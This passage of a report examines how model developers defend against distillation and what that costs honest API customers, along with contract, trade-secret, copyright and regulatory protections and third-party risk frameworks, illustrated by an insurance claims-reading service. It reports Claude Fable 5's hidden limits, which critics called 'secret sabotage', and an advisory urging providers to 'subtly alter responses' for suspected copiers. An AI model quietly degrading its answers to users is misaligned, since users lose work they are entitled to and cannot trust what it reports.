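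The classifier's weights are harder to protect by limiting transfer speed, because a model with a billion weights takes up only about two gigabytes. Someone could copy it out in 33 minutes at the limit of one megabyte a second, or carry it on a memory stick. The claims reader therefore depends on encryption, a short list of people who can open the file, and a record of every download. The classifier should return a category without its probabilities unless the insurer needs them.

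Only the developer can guard the reasoning trace, change how a private model's words are selected, or connect one suspicious account with 500 others. The claims reader can help by including the coded user identifier with each request, which lets the developer block one bad login without suspecting the whole company. If the claims reader moves to an open-weight model on its own servers, it also takes over the developer's jobs, including watching for copiers, who could then hide only among the claims reader's own traffic.

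## What do these defences cost honest services and their customers?

The developer's defences also apply to requests from companies that copy nothing. Most providers will have to change some software and put up with a few blocked requests. A provider whose normal work resembles copying could lose its service altogether. 许 reports that Anthropic admitted in October 2026 that its measures affect legitimate customers.

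### Software that has to change

In a task with several steps, the customer's software sends Claude's encrypted reasoning back with each new request. Anthropic's help article *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now checks whether the system prompt, the tools or the earlier messages have changed since Claude produced each block of reasoning. If they have, the request fails.

The claims reader needs no changes if it drafts each summary in a single request, because it has no earlier reasoning to send back. The claims-checking agent imagined earlier could have requests rejected. Anthropic names three ordinary practices that may need adjusting: summarising the early part of a long conversation to save space, inserting reminders, and changing the available tools partway through. If the agent swaps its policy-lookup tool for a repair-price tool halfway through a claim, the API rejects its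 next request even though the agent has copied nothing.

Anthropic offers its own ways to shorten conversations and change tools, both still in beta. Customers can also have the API drop the affected reasoning. The request then succeeds, but Claude continues without that reasoning. In the help article, Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase output tokens and recommends it only as a stopgap.

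The rule applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, so a stolen key from an old account no longer bypasses it there. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts opened since August 31, 2026, so the same program can work on one account and fail on another. If three insurers use the claims reader's old account and the fourth supplies a key from an account it opened in October, an agent that edits its history on Opus 5.5 would work for the first three and return errors for the fourth.

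Protecting personal data also becomes harder. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Preserved thinking*, tells customers who delete personal data from a conversation to also delete all the reasoning after the point where the data first appears. If the agent reads a policyholder's medical notes in its third step and the claims reader removes them later, Claude has to finish the claim without its reasoning from that step onwards.

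Switching accounts has a similar effect. With the newest models, only the account that produced a reasoning block, or a linked account, can use that block. If the claims reader moves a half-finished claim from Amazon Bedrock to Anthropic's own API during an outage, the request succeeds but Claude loses its earlier reasoning. The claims reader can still use a separate API key for each insurer if all the keys belong to one organisation.

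In January 2026, a fault in the check on these blocks caused the API to reject some of them as invalid for several hours. Anthropic's incident report, *Elevated errors* (2026), advised customers not to mix traffic between cloud platforms. It does not link the fault to measures against copying.

These defences also benefit honest customers. If someone leaks a transcript, outsiders cannot use another account to extract the reasoning in it. Keeping the history unchanged lets the API reuse more of its earlier processing, which makes requests faster and cheaper.

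Hiding the reasoning disadvantages customers and researchers even when the software works perfectly. Customers pay input prices for old reasoning that they send back but cannot read. Researchers have lost material for their work. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that fear of distillation is probably why Google began hiding Gemini's reasoning traces, which had supported prominent early research. The s1 experiment described earlier used traces of this kind.

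### False alarms

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the upper limit Anthropic gives for its reasoning-extraction classifier, a service that receives 10 million honest requests a month would wrongly block 10,000 of them. If those requests came from 1,000 providers sending 10,000 each, an average of 10 per provider would be blocked, but the effect would depend on how the blocks were distributed among the providers.

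| Where the false alarms fall | Blocked requests at each affected provider | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly on all 1,000 providers | 10 of 10,000 | Staff handle ten cases by hand |
| On ten providers | 1,000 of 10,000 | One request in ten fails |
| On one provider | 10,000 of 10,000 | The service stops |

All three rows have the same average, so a provider cannot tell from a low published rate how exposed it is. If none of its users is trying to extract reasoning, every block it receives for reasoning extraction is a mistake.

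These refusals are likely to cluster because the wording that triggers them can be in the system prompt, which the provider attaches to every request. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, they usually come from prompts that ask Claude to include its reasoning in the answer, for example in a field called "reasoning". Suppose the insurer's compliance team asks for a written reason beside each urgency rating, and the claims reader adds a "reasoning" field to its prompt on Monday morning. That one line could get most of the insurer's 10,000 claims blocked that day.

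A refusal might go unnoticed in the claims reader at first because it arrives as a normal response with empty content. A monitor that counts only errors would miss it, and the adjusters would open blank summaries. Claude can also refuse partway through an answer. Anthropic tells customers to discard the partial text, but software that fails to do so might file half a summary.

The fix is simple once someone finds the cause. The claims reader can ask for a short explanation or the evidence behind the rating, both of which Anthropic permits. Resending the same request probably won't help, and Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this kind of refusal.

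A classifier can block many harmless requests in one field. In August 2026, Anthropic cut Claude Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). That safeguard protects against biological weapons, not copying, but it too affected some customers more than others, depending on their subject.

### Paying for blocked requests

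An earlier version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, from June 2026, said that customers would not pay for a refusal that arrived before any output, and that it would not count against their usage limits. Under the current version, all these refusals count against usage limits, and customers also pay for those involving reasoning extraction, biology or the development of competing models. Those in other categories remain free.

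On average, false alarms would cost the claims reader very little. It pays about $3 million a year in model fees, so at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% it would spend at most about $3,000 a year on blocked requests.

A cluster of blocked claims would cost more. Reading the files accounts for about $0.29 of the $0.30 the claims reader pays the developer per claim. If the new "reasoning" field blocked all 10,000 of the insurer's claims in one day, the claims reader could pay up to $2,900 and get no summaries. If its software automatically retried each claim three times, the bill could reach $11,600, nearly four times the usual $3,000. The insurer would lose more than that, because its adjusters would have to read the files without summaries.

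A good argument for charging for blocked requests is that a copier may need hundreds of attempts for each success, and free refusals would let it keep trying at almost no cost. Anthropic also limits the charge to categories where it has measured few false alarms. But a provider that triggers a cluster of false alarms pays the same price per blocked request as a copier, even if its mistake was one line in a prompt.

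Anthropic also bears some of the cost of its defences. According to 许, it told customers that it had given up "meaningful" revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of distillers' paid traffic. At the Opus 4.5 prices used earlier, a trillion tokens would bring in $5 million if all were input and $25 million if all were output. Even five trillion output tokens would bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

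### Answers that get worse without notice

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that providers "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers so that the copied answers are less useful. These alterations are harder for a provider to detect than blocked requests.

Some of the advisory's warning signs, such as enterprise-scale traffic and new accounts that go straight to maximum usage, also fit an honest company that is growing. When the claims reader connects a fifth insurer through a new account, that account might go from nothing to 10,000 requests a day overnight.

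If the developer then altered its answers, the claims reader could take months to detect the added errors. Suppose 3% of the claims reader's summaries normally contain an error and the alterations raise that to 5%. The insurer would get 200 more faulty summaries a day. But a claims reader that checks 100 summaries a week by hand would expect to find five errors instead of three, which could easily be chance. It would need to check about 1,500 summaries from before the change and 1,500 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. At 100 a week, the second set alone would take 15 weeks, and the result would not show what caused the errors.

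A better test is to run the same past claims through a second account or another cloud platform and compare the answers. A run of 1,500 claims would cost about $450. But the provider would have to suspect the account first, and identical requests from two accounts might look like coordinated copying.

The agencies have reason to prefer subtle changes, because a copier can learn from visible refusals which requests to reword, and altering answers only for suspected accounts spares most customers. But the advisory also describes Chinese companies using "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures", so a well-equipped copier may notice the changes before an honest provider does. Subtle changes may not hurt the copier much either, since even deliberately wrong answers barely lowered the student's maths score in Jiang's experiments.

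### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic had already tried hidden limits in the Claude Fable 5 safeguards described earlier, but they applied to frontier model development, such as building the systems that train large models. The safeguards against distillation were to be visible. Anthropic announced the hidden limits when it released the model on June 9, 2026.

The company argued that its terms already forbid using Claude to develop competing models, and that the safeguards would avoid helping the people most willing to break those terms. Like false alarms, the affected requests would probably cluster, in this case at companies that train models.

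Ready (2026) objected in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that ordinary software companies now train models too. He runs a small travel app and had trained its ranking system himself. If Claude gave him bad advice about that system, he could not tell whether Claude had made a mistake, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden limit had applied. The claims reader's engineers would have the same doubt if Claude's advice made their classifier worse, although the limits were aimed at much larger projects.

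Other critics called the policy "secret sabotage", and Anthropic apologised on June 11, according to The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026). Dent (2026) reported the reversal the same day in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. Anthropic's documentation now describes a visible refusal that names the category and lets the customer try another model. It also warns that harmless machine-learning work can trigger a refusal.

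The critics had the stronger case for ordinary providers. A visible refusal lets an honest engineer stop looking for a fault that isn't there, though it may also help a few rule-breakers find the limit. The same objection applies to the advisory's recommendation three months later.

### Losing access

Anthropic's tighter identity checks probably add little more than paperwork for an established company like the claims reader, but a start-up may have to wait for approval before it can serve its first customer.

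Regional limits can exclude an honest customer permanently. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*. A London insurer with a Chinese parent could therefore be unable to buy access, even if it has never copied a model. The claims reader should check who owns an insurer before connecting it to a service that runs on Claude.

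A mistaken ban would be worse, because it would stop the service for every customer. The claims reader handles about 40,000 claims on a working day, so it would lose $40,000 in sales each working day it was banned. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many of its tens of thousands of bans for distillation were mistakes. If Anthropic had banned 50,000 accounts and one ban in 1,000 was wrong, 50 honest customers would have lost access.

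Developers can also cut off a provider that nobody suspects of copying. In June 2025, Varun Mohan, chief executive of the coding tool Windsurf, said that Anthropic had withdrawn nearly all of his company's direct access to Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and mentioned a shortage of computing power.

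Governments can also interrupt access. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 became available again on July 1, 2026, after US export controls that followed the discovery of a jailbreak. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only 22 days earlier.

| Reason for losing access | What the decision depends on | What the provider can say in reply |
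|---|---|---|
| Suspected copying | The account's traffic | It can show logs that match requests to real claims and logins |
| Competition | The provider's owner or products | Very little, because nobody disputes what it did |
| Region or ownership | Where the customer is and who owns it | It can correct a factual mistake |
| Government order | Law or national security | Nothing that the developer can act on alone |

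Windsurf could see that a sale to OpenAI might upset Anthropic, but a ban for suspected copying can come without warning, because the cause may be a stolen key or one of the insurer's 400 adjusters. The claims-reading service would then have to work out who sent the suspicious requests while it was offline. If it has kept logs that link each request to a login, it might find out the same day.

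## What protection do contracts and the law give?

A contract lets a developer or provider cut off a customer that copies its model, but the developer or provider can rarely use it to recover the full cost of the damage, and it does not bind anyone who hasn't agreed to it. Other legal claims exist, but courts have barely tested them on distillation. According to Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, no published decision directly addresses the issue. The insurer, at the end of the chain, can usually claim only from the claims reader.

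### What the developers' terms require

The table compares Anthropic's commercial terms, OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025 and the December 22, 2025 version of Google Cloud's terms, which Google has since replaced.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on outputs | No competing models without approval | No competing models, with two exceptions | No similar or competing products, and no replacing a Google model |
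| Ownership of outputs | The customer, if it complies with the terms | The customer | Google asserts no ownership of new material |
| The customer's own users | The customer answers for all activity under its account | The same, including people who use its application | The customer must not allow users to break the restrictions |
| Grounds for suspension | Reasonable belief that the customer or any user is breaking the rules | A breach, a legal requirement or a security emergency | Any suspected breach of the restrictions |
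| Cover if a third party sues over intellectual property | Training data and outputs | The service and outputs | Training data and unmodified outputs |

If the claims reader trains a new sorter on the leased model's answers and keeps it on its own servers, OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules probably allow this, subject to the doubts described at the start. It would probably breach the Google Cloud terms. Those terms prohibit customers from using outputs to "substitute, replace, or circumvent the use of a Google Model", and the sorter's purpose is to replace calls to the leased model. The terms make an exception for a fine-tuned version of Google's own model.

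Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in force since March 23, forbid extracting its models and developing models that compete with Google's services, but do not repeat the ban on replacing a Google model. The same Gemini model can therefore come with different rules depending on which Google contract the customer signed.

All three developers expect the claims reader to prevent misuse by its users. If one of the insurer's 400 adjusters collects answers for a competitor, the claims reader is responsible for that traffic. OpenAI may first ask the claims reader to suspend the adjuster. OpenAI also forbids customers from transferring API keys to or from third parties, so an insurer that gives the claims reader its own OpenAI key arguably breaches OpenAI's terms. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* let Anthropic keep and review the inputs and outputs of models it designates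 as "Covered Models", which matters when the inputs are medical notes.

A suspended provider can recover very little. Anthropic accepts no liability for losses from a suspension that its terms allow. If Anthropic's suspicion was unreasonable, the claims reader could sue, but the terms exclude lost profits and the cost of a replacement service, which would make up most of its losses. They cap other damages at 12 months' fees, or about $3 million for the claims reader. Anthropic and OpenAI promise reasonable efforts to restore access once the problem is fixed.

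The cover in the last row of the table is an indemnity, a promise to pay the costs of a lawsuit against someone else. OpenAI's current service terms exclude outputs that the customer has modified or combined with other companies' products, and Anthropic has similar exclusions, so either company could argue that a lawsuit arose from the claims reader's part of the work. The claims reader also indemnifies Anthropic, and must defend it if an adjuster breaks Anthropic's ban on competing models and a third party sues Anthropic over it.

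### Breach of contract

To win a breach-of-contract claim, the service owner must prove that the copier agreed to the terms, broke them and caused a loss. LinkedIn succeeded with this claim against hiQ Labs, which scraped LinkedIn members' public profiles. A federal appeals court held in 2022 that the scraping probably did not violate computer-misuse law, but later that year a lower court found that it violated LinkedIn's user agreement.

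A breach-of-contract claim fails against anyone who never accepted the terms. SenseTime, which Anthropic accuses of buying transcripts from data vendors, could train on Claude's answers without opening an account. Someone who opens a fake account accepts the terms, but the developer must prove which company they were working for.

Even against a known customer, the damages may be small, because Anthropic's contract caps both sides' liability. Suppose a business openly bought $800,000 worth of answers, the earlier estimate for the February campaigns. As the terms are written, it would owe Anthropic at most $800,000 in damages and nothing for lost profits. A copier using fake accounts could not rely on that cap, because California law, which governs most of these contracts, does not let people limit liability for their own fraud. OpenAI's agreement, by contrast, allows claims for lost profits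 when a customer breaks the restrictions, and lifts the cap for wilful misconduct.

A copier may also argue that copyright law overrides the contract. In 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed X's claims against Bright Data, a company that scrapes public posts, partly because X was trying to control copying that Congress had left to copyright law. X did not own the copyright in its users' posts, and a developer that gives customers ownership of its model's outputs faces a similar objection.

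Anthropic and OpenAI send most disputes with business customers to private arbitration, which may be one reason for the lack of published decisions. Both can still ask a court for an order to stop the copying, which is probably worth more to them than damages.

The claims reader's strongest legal claim is for breach of contract, because it has signed agreements with all its customers. But the wording of those agreements may still leave room for dispute. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) describes a court case between Fastcase, which licensed legal data to Alexi, and Alexi, which used the data in an AI product. Fastcase said that the licence did not cover this use, and Alexi replied that the parties had never meant to rule it out. An insurer that trained its own model on the claims reader's summaries could make the same argument if their contract did not mention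 training.

### Trade secrets

Under US federal law, a trade secret must be valuable because others do not know it, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner must also show misappropriation, such as acquiring the secret by improper means. Private weights meet the first two tests easily. The claims reader's classifier and store of past claims probably would too, if few people can open the files.

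It is much less clear whether answers sold to the public can be secret. The law also permits reverse engineering, or buying a product and studying how it works. Beck Reed Riden sets out the counterargument that the developer deliberately sold only limited access to the model, and the copier agreed not to use it to build a competitor. Whether breaking such a promise makes the copying improper is an open question.

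The most useful decided case is *Compulife Software v. Newman*, in which the defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. A federal appeals court held in 2020 that taking quotes on this scale could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. In 2024 the same court upheld a finding that the defendants had misappropriated a trade secret.

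The court's reasoning depended on the bot collecting far more than any human could. It might apply to a campaign as large as the one Alibaba is accused of, but it applies poorly to a competitor that submits 100 claims a day to the claims reader for 100 working days. An office of human adjusters could submit that many, and the resulting 10,000 summaries may be enough to make a good copy.

OpenEvidence's lawsuits over its system prompt could have clarified the law. JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm* reports that Pathway argued its queries were lawful reverse engineering through a public interface. Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models* adds that Pathway denied the system prompt was secret, because anyone could ask for it. OpenEvidence then dropped its trade-secret and copyright claims against Pathway but kept its contract claim, so the court never decided whether extracting a prompt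 this way is improper.

OpenEvidence dropped the rest of its case against Pathway in October 2025, after its competitor Doximity bought Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence planned to pursue the allegations in its suit against Doximity. OpenEvidence settled with a third company, Veracity Health, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025). Troutman (2025) sees the Doximity case as raising the same unsettled question of whether details that a model freely gives out can still be secret.

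The claims reader would have a somewhat better legal case than the owner of a public chatbot, because only people with a login under a signed contract can query its product. If a former employee took the classifier to a competitor, the company would have a familiar kind of legal claim against the employee but a harder one against the competitor. A federal judge dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI in June 2026 because asking new hires about past work did not amount to encouraging them to steal secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

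Proving what the copier did with the answers is also hard. Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, but said it was standard practice to use other AIs to validate one's own. Validation means checking a model against another's answers without training on them. Distillation and validation both produce large numbers of structured requests, so a developer may need the copier's internal records to tell them apart.

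The accounts of the 2026 campaigns cited earlier describe bans, public reports and letters to lawmakers, but no lawsuit by a developer against anyone for copying its model. Lichtenberg noted on February 24 that Anthropic had not announced a lawsuit against the three companies it had just accused.

### Copyright

A copyright claim requires a protected work, an owner and copying of protected expression. The first two are doubtful for a model's answers. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that US copyright requires a human author. The US Copyright Office concluded the same year that a prompt alone does not normally give a user enough control over the output to count as its author. If Claude drafts the entire summary of an insurance claim for a burst pipe, for example, probably nobody owns the copyright in that summary.

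If copyright did protect the summary, OpenAI could not easily sue over it, because OpenAI's terms transfer any rights it has in the output to the customer. Anthropic's terms do this only if the customer complies with them. Anthropic might therefore keep the rights if a customer broke the terms by distilling Claude, although copyright may not protect the output at all.

Copyright gives the claims reader more protection for text its staff wrote. Its system prompt is several pages of human work, so a competitor that pasted it into a rival product could be infringing. A competitor that wrote new instructions to get the same results probably wouldn't be infringing, because copyright protects wording, not methods.

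Copyright has helped one company against an AI competitor. In February 2025, a federal court in Delaware ruled that Ross Intelligence had infringed Thomson Reuters' copyright by training a legal search tool on its editors' summaries, and rejected Ross's fair-use defence. Ross appealed. The ruling is a weak precedent for text written by Claude because humans wrote those summaries.

US law also forbids bypassing technical protection on a copyrighted work. OpenAI encrypts its reasoning traces, but a trace written by a model may not be a copyrighted work, so the law may not cover bypassing that encryption.

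### Computer misuse

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access granted. To sue, a company must usually show at least $5,000 in losses, such as the cost of investigating an intrusion. In the earlier hypothetical, the thief with the claims reader's API key added only $43 a day to the bill, so investigation costs would make up most of the loss.

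The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies most clearly to someone who uses a stolen API key, because that person had no permission at all. The case is weakest against a paying customer who breaks a rule about training, because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that someone who is entitled to certain information does not violate the Act merely by using it for a forbidden purpose.

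According to Just Security, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act may fit copying through fraudulent accounts better than trade-secret law does, because the copiers used false credentials to get around access restrictions. Facebook won a comparable case in 2016 against Power Ventures, which kept accessing Facebook's site after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. That ruling would help against a copier that returned after a ban. It would help less against people in China, where Just Security expects a US indictment to be difficult to enforce.

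### What Washington has done

US policy has moved faster than the courts, but it has targeted Chinese companies. The measures below would not affect an American competitor that copied the claims reader.

| Measure | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| White House memorandum NSTM-4 | April 2026 | Issued; states government policy |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Before the House in 2026 | Not law as of November 15, 2026 |
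| Export listing of Zhipu | January 2025 | In force, but for helping China's military |
| Export listing of other accused companies | Proposed during 2026 | Advocates were still calling for it in mid-November |
| House joint report | November 20, 2026 | Recommendations only |

NSTM-4, the Kratsios memorandum quoted earlier, can direct federal agencies, but it cannot make distillation a crime or give Anthropic a right to sue.

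Hansen (2026) explains in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* that the bill would create a formal process for imposing export restrictions. The Secretary of State would identify companies involved in unauthorised extraction, and a government committee would vote on adding them to the Entity List. American companies need a licence to export controlled goods and technology to anyone on that list. Hansen, who supports the bill, notes that US law does not explicitly prohibit distillation.

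The government can already list a company under existing rules, without the bill. It needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company threatens national security or foreign policy interests. Just Security argues that the evidence against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax meets this standard.

A listing would probably hurt these companies more by restricting their access to chips than by keeping them away from Claude. Zhipu had been on the list for about 17 months when, according to Anthropic, it began the campaign of June and July 2026. Listed Chinese companies have also set up new subsidiaries within weeks. A rule covering companies at least half owned by a listed one would close that gap, but a trade truce suspended it until November 2026, so the effect of a new listing depends on whether the suspension has ended.

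The report published by the House Homeland Security Committee has about one page of recommendations under the heading "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction", compared with five on sharing threat information and strengthening defences. None of the recommendations under that heading will take effect unless Congress or an agency acts.

An Entity List entry alone would not stop the claims reader from running model weights it had already downloaded. Full blocking sanctions, which Just Security proposes as a last step, would go further by generally barring American companies from doing business with a blocked company. If Moonshot were blocked, a provider would have to stop paying for its API.

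### Europe and China

EU trade-secret law also allows people to study and test a publicly available product. It permits contracts that forbid this, so a developer would again depend on its terms.

The EU gives databases a protection that US law lacks. A company established in the EU that has invested substantially in collecting, checking or presenting data can stop others from extracting a substantial part of it, or from repeatedly taking small parts in a way that harms the investment. If the claims reader were a European company, it might be able to use this right to stop someone from copying its store of past claims query by query. A collection of model answers is less likely to be protected, because the EU's highest court held in 2004 that investment in creating data does not count.

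The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the official template covers synthetic data. The summary could help a customer find out where a model came from, but it does not entitle the customer to compensation.

Chinese law is less permissive than the government's public defence of distillation might suggest. A revised unfair-competition law, in force since October 15, 2025, forbids businesses from obtaining a competitor's lawfully held data by fraud or by bypassing technical controls. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of doing much the same. In 2025, a Beijing court protected the structure and parameters of a model behind one of Douyin's photo effects. That case involved copying the model itself, and a foreign developer would still have to persuade a Chinese court that the law also covers the answers its model gave to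 paying customers.

### What the insurer can claim, and from whom

The insurer has no contract with the developer and owns no part of the frontier model, so it has no legal claim if a stranger distils the model, even if the resulting price war ruins the claims reader. The insurer's rights depend on what the claims reader promised it.

| What happens | Who the insurer can claim from | Main obstacle |
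|---|---|---|
| A developer suspends the claims reader | The claims reader, if it promised to keep the service running | The cap on damages and the claims reader's cash |
| The service has to replace a model accused of being a copy | The claims reader, if it misdescribed the model or promised it had the necessary rights | Proving that the broken promise caused the loss |
| A router or developer passes on claims files | The claims reader, for breach of confidentiality or data protection duties | Finding out which files left, and when |
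| A competitor extracts past claims through the product | The claims reader, and perhaps the competitor | Proving who took them |

The risk of a developer suing the insurer for using a copied model seems low for now. Anthropic has no contract claim against the insurer, which never agreed to its terms. Trade-secret law can reach a later user who "knew or had reason to know" that someone had obtained the secret improperly, and Anthropic's public accusations make it harder for a company that uses Qwen 3.5, 3.6 or 3.7 to plead ignorance. But Anthropic would first have to prove that Alibaba took a trade secret. The insurer's risk would be greater if it received a specific warning and ignored it.

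The insurer could expect little protection from the cloud provider or the model's developer. Google's indemnity excludes open-weight models that customers run on its cloud under separate licences, and developers commonly publish weights without any warranty. If the claims reader hosts its own copy of Qwen, it has to make any promise about the model's origin.

The insurer also remains responsible to its policyholders. Under EU data protection law, a policyholder harmed by unlawful use of their medical notes can claim compensation from either the insurer or the claims reader, if that party was responsible. If the insurer pays, it can recover the claims reader's share.

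Suppose the claims reader's contract caps damages at one year's fees, a common limit. Six months without the service would cost the insurer $5 million, but it pays $2.5 million a year in fees, so it could recover at most half its loss. If all four insurers made the same claim, the claims reader would owe $10 million and have $5 million in the bank. Under Anthropic's terms, it could not pass any of that on to Anthropic after a permitted suspension.

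## How can third-party risk frameworks be extended to cover copying?

The insurer could recover only part of its losses from the claims reader, so it needs to prevent or prepare for the rest. It probably has a third-party risk process it can use. Most published frameworks for these processes concentrate on whether a supplier protects its customer's data. They contain much less about whether the supplier can protect its own model, or what happens to the customer if someone copies it. The insurer can fill this gap by adding to its existing inventory, questionnaire and contracts, and by requiring a tested second model.

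### What the main frameworks cover

The Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators issued the *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* in June 2023. It is a good starting point because it covers planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, monitoring and termination in detail. It is written for banks and is not binding, but an insurer can use it as a checklist.

Its information security advice covers the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of the bank's data. The claims reader could meet that standard and still leave its classifier unprotected, because the classifier is not the insurer's data. The guidance mentions neither AI nor model copying.

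The regulators proposed a shorter replacement for the 2023 guidance on September 11, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), it omits the lists of points to consider in contracts and monitoring, and lets banks skip extensive inventories of low-risk suppliers. The 2023 version still applies because the proposal is open for public comment until December 16, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The replacement would be less useful against copying because the lists it omits include the points most closely related to copying, which are data resale, subcontractors and access to source code.

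US bank regulators also have guidance on the risks of models themselves, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) revised in April 2026. The OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) notes that the guidance covers products bought from vendors. But American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* quotes a passage stating that generative and agentic AI "are not within the scope of this guidance". A bank that bought the claims-reading service could perhaps apply the guidance to the classifier, but not to the frontier model that drafts the summaries.

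The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has been binding on most European insurers since January 2025. Under Article 28, insurers must keep a register of all contracts for technology services and have tested exit plans for the important ones. Article 29 requires them to consider, before signing, how hard the supplier would be to replace and whether a long chain of subcontractors would be hard to supervise. Article 30 sets minimum contract terms, including data protection and the return of data if the supplier fails, and adds audit rights and a transition period for important services. These articles deal well with a supplier's collapse, whatever the cause, but none of them mentions model extraction.

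The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists the extraction of models through their interfaces among common security concerns. However, Govern 6, the part on suppliers, covers other problems: infringement of a third party's intellectual property (Govern 6.1) and plans for the failure of high-risk third-party AI (Govern 6.2).

NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI adds actions to Govern 6.2. One is to document risks along the supply chain to "identify over-reliance on third-party data and to identify fallbacks", as quoted in myctrl.tools' *GV-6.2-001*. Myctrl.tools also lists actions covering backup copies of model weights, tests of fallback systems and contracts that let a vendor terminate arbitrarily. All of these help when a supplier's model stops working, but they do not help an insurer judge what happens when a competitor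 has a copy of a model that still works.

NIST's general supply-chain guidance, SP 800-161, covers records of where components came from and agreements to report compromises. An organisation could apply both to models, but it would have to decide for itself that a copied model counts as a compromise.

In February 2026, the US Treasury released a voluntary AI risk framework for financial services, which more than 100 financial institutions, including insurers, helped develop. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) explains that a company first answers a questionnaire about its use of AI. The answers determine how many of the framework's 230 control objectives apply, from 21 for a company new to AI to all 230 for one that relies on it throughout. The questionnaire covers six subjects, including third-party AI and data sensitivity, but not whether a competitor could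 copy a supplier's service. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, the control objectives cover third-party risk, so the insurer could add its questions about copying there. In *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026), ZwillGen expects the framework to influence vendor oversight and contract negotiations even though it creates no legal duties.

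The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, comes closest to covering copying, and it treats model theft as a category of threat. Version 1.1 of its AI Controls Matrix has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes a domain dedicated to model security. Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix* also lists supply chains and portability (the ability to move a service elsewhere).

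The matrix requires companies to "Conduct independent audit and assurance assessments according to relevant standards at least annually". The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) limits each assessment to what the assessed company is responsible for. A good report on the model developer would therefore not cover the claims reader's classifier. Even with good reports on both, the insurer would still have to work out what a successful copy would cost it.

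*AI Vendor Risk*, by the law firm Holland & Hart, also leaves out the copying of a supplier's model. It lists other new risks from AI suppliers, such as biased or false answers, unlicensed training data and dependence on a few developers. It recommends extending the existing process instead of building a separate one for AI, which makes sense for copying too.

### Inventory

The insurer's list of suppliers probably has one line for the claims reader. To cover copying, the list should have a line for each part of the service, show where the model came from, and name every company that handles the data.

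| Part of the service | Model or data | Origin | Who else handles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Frontier model, with its exact version | The developer that leases it out | The cloud platform, and any router |
| Sorting | Fine-tuned classifier | An open-weight model, with its developer and version | Nobody, if it stays on the claims reader's servers |
| Past claims | Store of 20,000 settled claims | The insurers | The drafting model's host receives excerpts |
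| Backup drafting | None yet | n/a | n/a |

Many organisations would first need a complete, current vendor list. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) finds that many healthcare organisations have incomplete or outdated ones. MITRE's *SAFE-AI* lists unclear model origins as a significant concern and notes that buyers lack ways to judge where a model came from. The insurer will therefore have to rely on the claims reader for most entries, at least until it has seen some evidence.

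The list also goes out of date faster than most, because the claims reader can change models quickly. If the claims reader uses a router, the insurer cannot record every choice the router makes, so it should record the companies the router is allowed to use.

### Tiering

Companies usually sort suppliers into tiers by how much harm a failure would cause, and examine the top tier most closely. To cover copying, they can also consider how much a supplier's business depends on something a competitor could copy.

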